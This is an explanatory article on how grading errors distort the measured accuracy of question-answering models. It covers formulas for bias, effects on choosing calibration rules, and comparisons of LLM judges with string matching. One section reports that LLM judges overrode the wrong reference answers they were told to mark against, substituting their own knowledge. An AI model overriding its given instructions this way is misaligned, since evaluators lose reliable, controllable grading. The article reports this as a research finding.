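Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, $r$ the share of its correct answers that the rule rejects and $a$ the share of its wrong answers that the rule accepts. The correct answers that earn credit make up $(1-r)p$ of the total, and the wrong answers that earn credit make up $a(1-p)$, so

$$\text{observed accuracy}=(1-r)\,p+a\,(1-p)$$

With containment's rates, a model that is right 60% of the time appears to be right 45% of the time:

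$$0.716\times0.6+0.058\times0.4=0.453$$

If two models have the same error rates, subtracting their observed scores shows what happens to the gap between them:

$$\text{observed gap}=(1-r-a)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

The next table applies both formulas to the measured rates.

| Grader | A true 60% reads as | A true 10-point lead reads as |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 11% | 1.7 points |
| Containment | 45% | 6.6 points |
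| BEM | 67% | 4.5 points |
| LLM judge with references | 49% | 7.8 points |
| FactForm | 58% | 8.5 points |

When a grader's error rates are the same for two models, they shrink the better model's lead but can't reverse it, as long as $r+a$ is below 1. A real reversal requires error rates that differ between models, as they did by a wide margin in the 2023 regrading of Natural Questions.

Suppose a verbose model is right 70% of the time and containment has the rates above on its answers. It scores $0.716\times0.7+0.058\times0.3$, or 52%. A terse model is right only 60% of the time, but its wording is close to the references. With assumed rates of $r=0.05$ and $a=0.01$, it scores $0.95\times0.6+0.01\times0.4$, or 57%. The less accurate model leads by five points, and the verbose model would have to be right 78% of the time to match its score.

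False acceptances and false rejections cancel out when $rp=a(1-p)$, or $p=a/(a+r)$. For containment, that is an accuracy of 17%. Containment understates the accuracy of models above that level and overstates it for models below, which can include weak models on a very hard benchmark.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can work backwards:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed accuracy}-a}{1-r-a}$$

The rates have to come from a hand-checked sample of that model's answers, since another model's rates may be quite different. The correction also magnifies errors in the observed score. With exact match, the denominator is 0.169, so a one-point error becomes about six points in the estimate. With containment, the same error becomes 1.5 points.

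### Choosing when a model should abstain

Wrong marks also affect decisions based on them. Many applications show an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Models often state too much or too little confidence, so developers compare several rules for adjusting it and keep the one that best fits a set of marked answers.

In the pilot study behind the 141 answers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model answered questions from NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then stated the probability that each answer was correct. Feng and colleagues compared this raw confidence with a constant value and with two standard adjustments, Platt scaling (which fits a smooth S-shaped curve) and isotonic regression (which fits a series of rising steps). They judged all four by Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the mark (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

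The researchers used exact-match marks to choose the rules on one set of questions, then tested the rules on another. On the 141 test answers, the chosen rules appeared 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact-match marks. When humans marked the same answers, the rules were 0.103 worse than raw confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166.

For example, one correct answer had a raw confidence of 1.00, which the isotonic rule lowered to 0.72. With the human mark of 1, the squared gap between confidence and mark is 0 for raw confidence and $0.28^2\approx0.08$ for the isotonic rule, so raw confidence scores better. Exact match marked the answer wrong. With a mark of 0, the squared gaps are 1 and $0.72^2\approx0.52$, so the isotonic rule now scores better.

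The same holds for any set of answers. Let two rules give answer $i$ the confidences $u_i$ and $v_i$, let $Y_i$ be the human mark and $s_i$ the grader's mark, and let $D$ be the first rule's Brier score minus the second's. When the squares are expanded, the terms $s_i^2$ and $Y_i^2$ are the same for both rules and cancel, which leaves

$$D_s-D_Y=-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v_i)(s_i-Y_i)$$

For the answer above, the term in the sum is $(0.72-1.00)(0-1)=0.28$, and multiplying by −2 gives a shift of −0.56 towards the isotonic rule. A wrong mark changes the comparison only where the two rules give different confidences, and there a false rejection always favours the less confident rule.

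Exact match's errors were all in that direction, since it rejected 48 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The total shift was 0.342, the sum of 0.239 and 0.103. The identity implies that the chosen rules gave those 48 answers, on average, about 0.50 less confidence than the model had stated.

In use, such rules make a model abstain when it knows the answer. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 answers, and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

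The effect was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. An adjusted rule again did better than raw confidence under exact match, this time by 0.121. Under human marking it did worse by 0.017, but the interval runs from −0.031 to 0.060, so there may be no real difference. Counting the model's 32 refusals as failures raises the gap under human marking to 0.051, with an interval above zero.

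Using a better grader doesn't clearly lead to the best rule either. Choosing by FactForm's marks did give the best rule on both sets, but the team had developed FactForm on those answers. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, with confidence ratings from the Qwen model, Platt scaling was narrowly best under human marks. Isotonic regression came out best under FactForm and most other graders, and it was only 0.002 worse than Platt scaling. The constant came out best under exact match and token F1, and it was 0.042 worse.

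### Judges and string rules compared elsewhere

Other teams have also found that judges agree with people better than string rules do. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight open models answer questions from four reading benchmarks, including DROP and HotpotQA. Two authors marked the answers to 200 questions by hand. They dropped 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 1,288 answers. The table gives the correlation between each score and the human marks, averaged over the eight models.

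| Score | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Moving the F1 threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.45. The best judge did especially well on numbers, which the string rules handled poorly in 1999, and less well on job titles. It showed no bias towards answers from its own model family. These correlations are probably slightly higher than they would be in ordinary use, where a benchmark keeps its wrong reference answers, since nearly one in five questions here had one.

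*VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, reports a similar gap. Two of Google's Gemma models, used as judges, had rank correlations of about 0.8 with human marks, while those of exact match and F1 were below 0.5. In one example, the reference answer names the broad region that cyclones affect, and the response lists the states in it.

String scores do better when the aim is to rank systems that answer with names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, several word- and character-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human marks across systems, because so many answers were names. For individual answers, LLM judges did better than any other automatic score, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. In the TREC results, too, the system rankings were reliable even though the marks behind them were not.

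Current judges agree with people on somewhat more than 90% of answers, and their remaining errors can be too strict or too generous. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that ask for lists, the judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and was slightly strict, giving GPT-5.4 an F1 of 0.328 where people gave it 0.349. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people on 90% to 93% of answers and was slightly generous. It scored all four tested models 0.9 to 2.0 points too high but ranked them correctly. It raised its own score the most, but only by half a point more than the next model's, which is too little to show favouritism.

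### When the reference is wrong or missing

A judge that relies on the references also repeats their mistakes. The answers that Feng and colleagues used for development included 26 that EVOUNA marks incorrect but people judged correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Other judges have the opposite fault and overrule the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark sentences against them. Half of the sentences agreed with the new reference and should have passed, so a judge that guessed would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same kind.

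| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference they were given. When the new reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that this knowledge was overriding the instructions. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, and size made little difference within a model family. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the tests on four benchmarks, so choosing a good judge removes most of the problem.

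Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A judge that overrules "Cleveland" is right about Ohio, but the same behavior would ruin a test of model editing, where researchers often insert a false fact on purpose and need the judge to accept it. A string search checks the answer only against the reference, so it can't make this mistake.

Without a reference answer, language-model judges tend to be too lenient. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in three languages. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some set-ups, and human marks on a sample mostly agreed with the new verdicts.

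*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much a judge improves when given background knowledge or the reference answer. Over 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong outputs, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although this was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

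### One judge, two kinds of evidence

SAGE-QA, by Sekharan and colleagues, compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Answers that passed exact match kept full credit. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna judged the rest twice, first seeing only the references and the answer, then seeing the passage, the question and the answer but no references.

On questions the passage answers, 888 of Claude's responses and 599 of Gemini's failed exact match. The judge gave 35.5% of these Claude responses at least 0.95 out of 1 when it compared them with the references, and 95.3% when it compared them with the passage. For Gemini, the figures were 41.2% and 94.0%.

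| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.21 | 86.66 |
| Judge with references, partial credit | 92.81 | 91.67 |
| Judge with references, full credit for 0.95 or more, otherwise none | 88.36 | 89.13 |
| Judge with passage, partial credit | 97.96 | 98.02 |

The third row, calculated from the paper's counts, changes how to read the second. Claude leads only if partly equivalent answers earn partial credit, so an evaluator who wants answers to mean the same as the reference will prefer Gemini. The judge scored 493 of Claude's answers and 275 of Gemini's between 0.80 and 0.94, the range its instructions reserve for answers with a meaningful omission or addition.

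When given the passage, the judge also accepted more than 90% of the two models' answers to questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. Some of those labels may be wrong, but judges without a reference answer also tend to accept too many answers. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Long answers and repeated runs

In that 2023 regrading, judges often accepted long answers with unsupported claims, although GPT-4 did so much less than InstructGPT. This weakness has probably shrunk, since the judge in the EVOUNA comparison accepted 2.7% of wrong answers, many of them from 2023 chat systems. The samples are too different to measure the change.

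Judges' marks also vary between runs. On EVOUNA, two runs of the same reference-based judge differed by 0.016 to 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer and larger models are more consistent than older ones but still often fall short of the usual standards of reliability. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that when judges have no reference, their ratings crowd near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell good answers from mediocre ones.

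Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but not any consistent bias. Some judges also decline to give a verdict. In development tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that judges called impossible to judge were correct, so leaving them out of the total would remove mostly correct answers.

Errors of this size matter much more when two scores differ by a fraction of a point than when they differ by ten points. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide whether a model should keep its first answer or rewrite it after a search. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with an independent annotator on 93.2% of first answers and 91.6% of rewritten ones. With this judge's grades, the program raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models they tested, by 0.12 to 0.19 points, depending on the search method, and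 all three gains were statistically significant. When a second judge graded the same answers, the gains fell to between 0.05 and 0.12 points, and only one was still significant.
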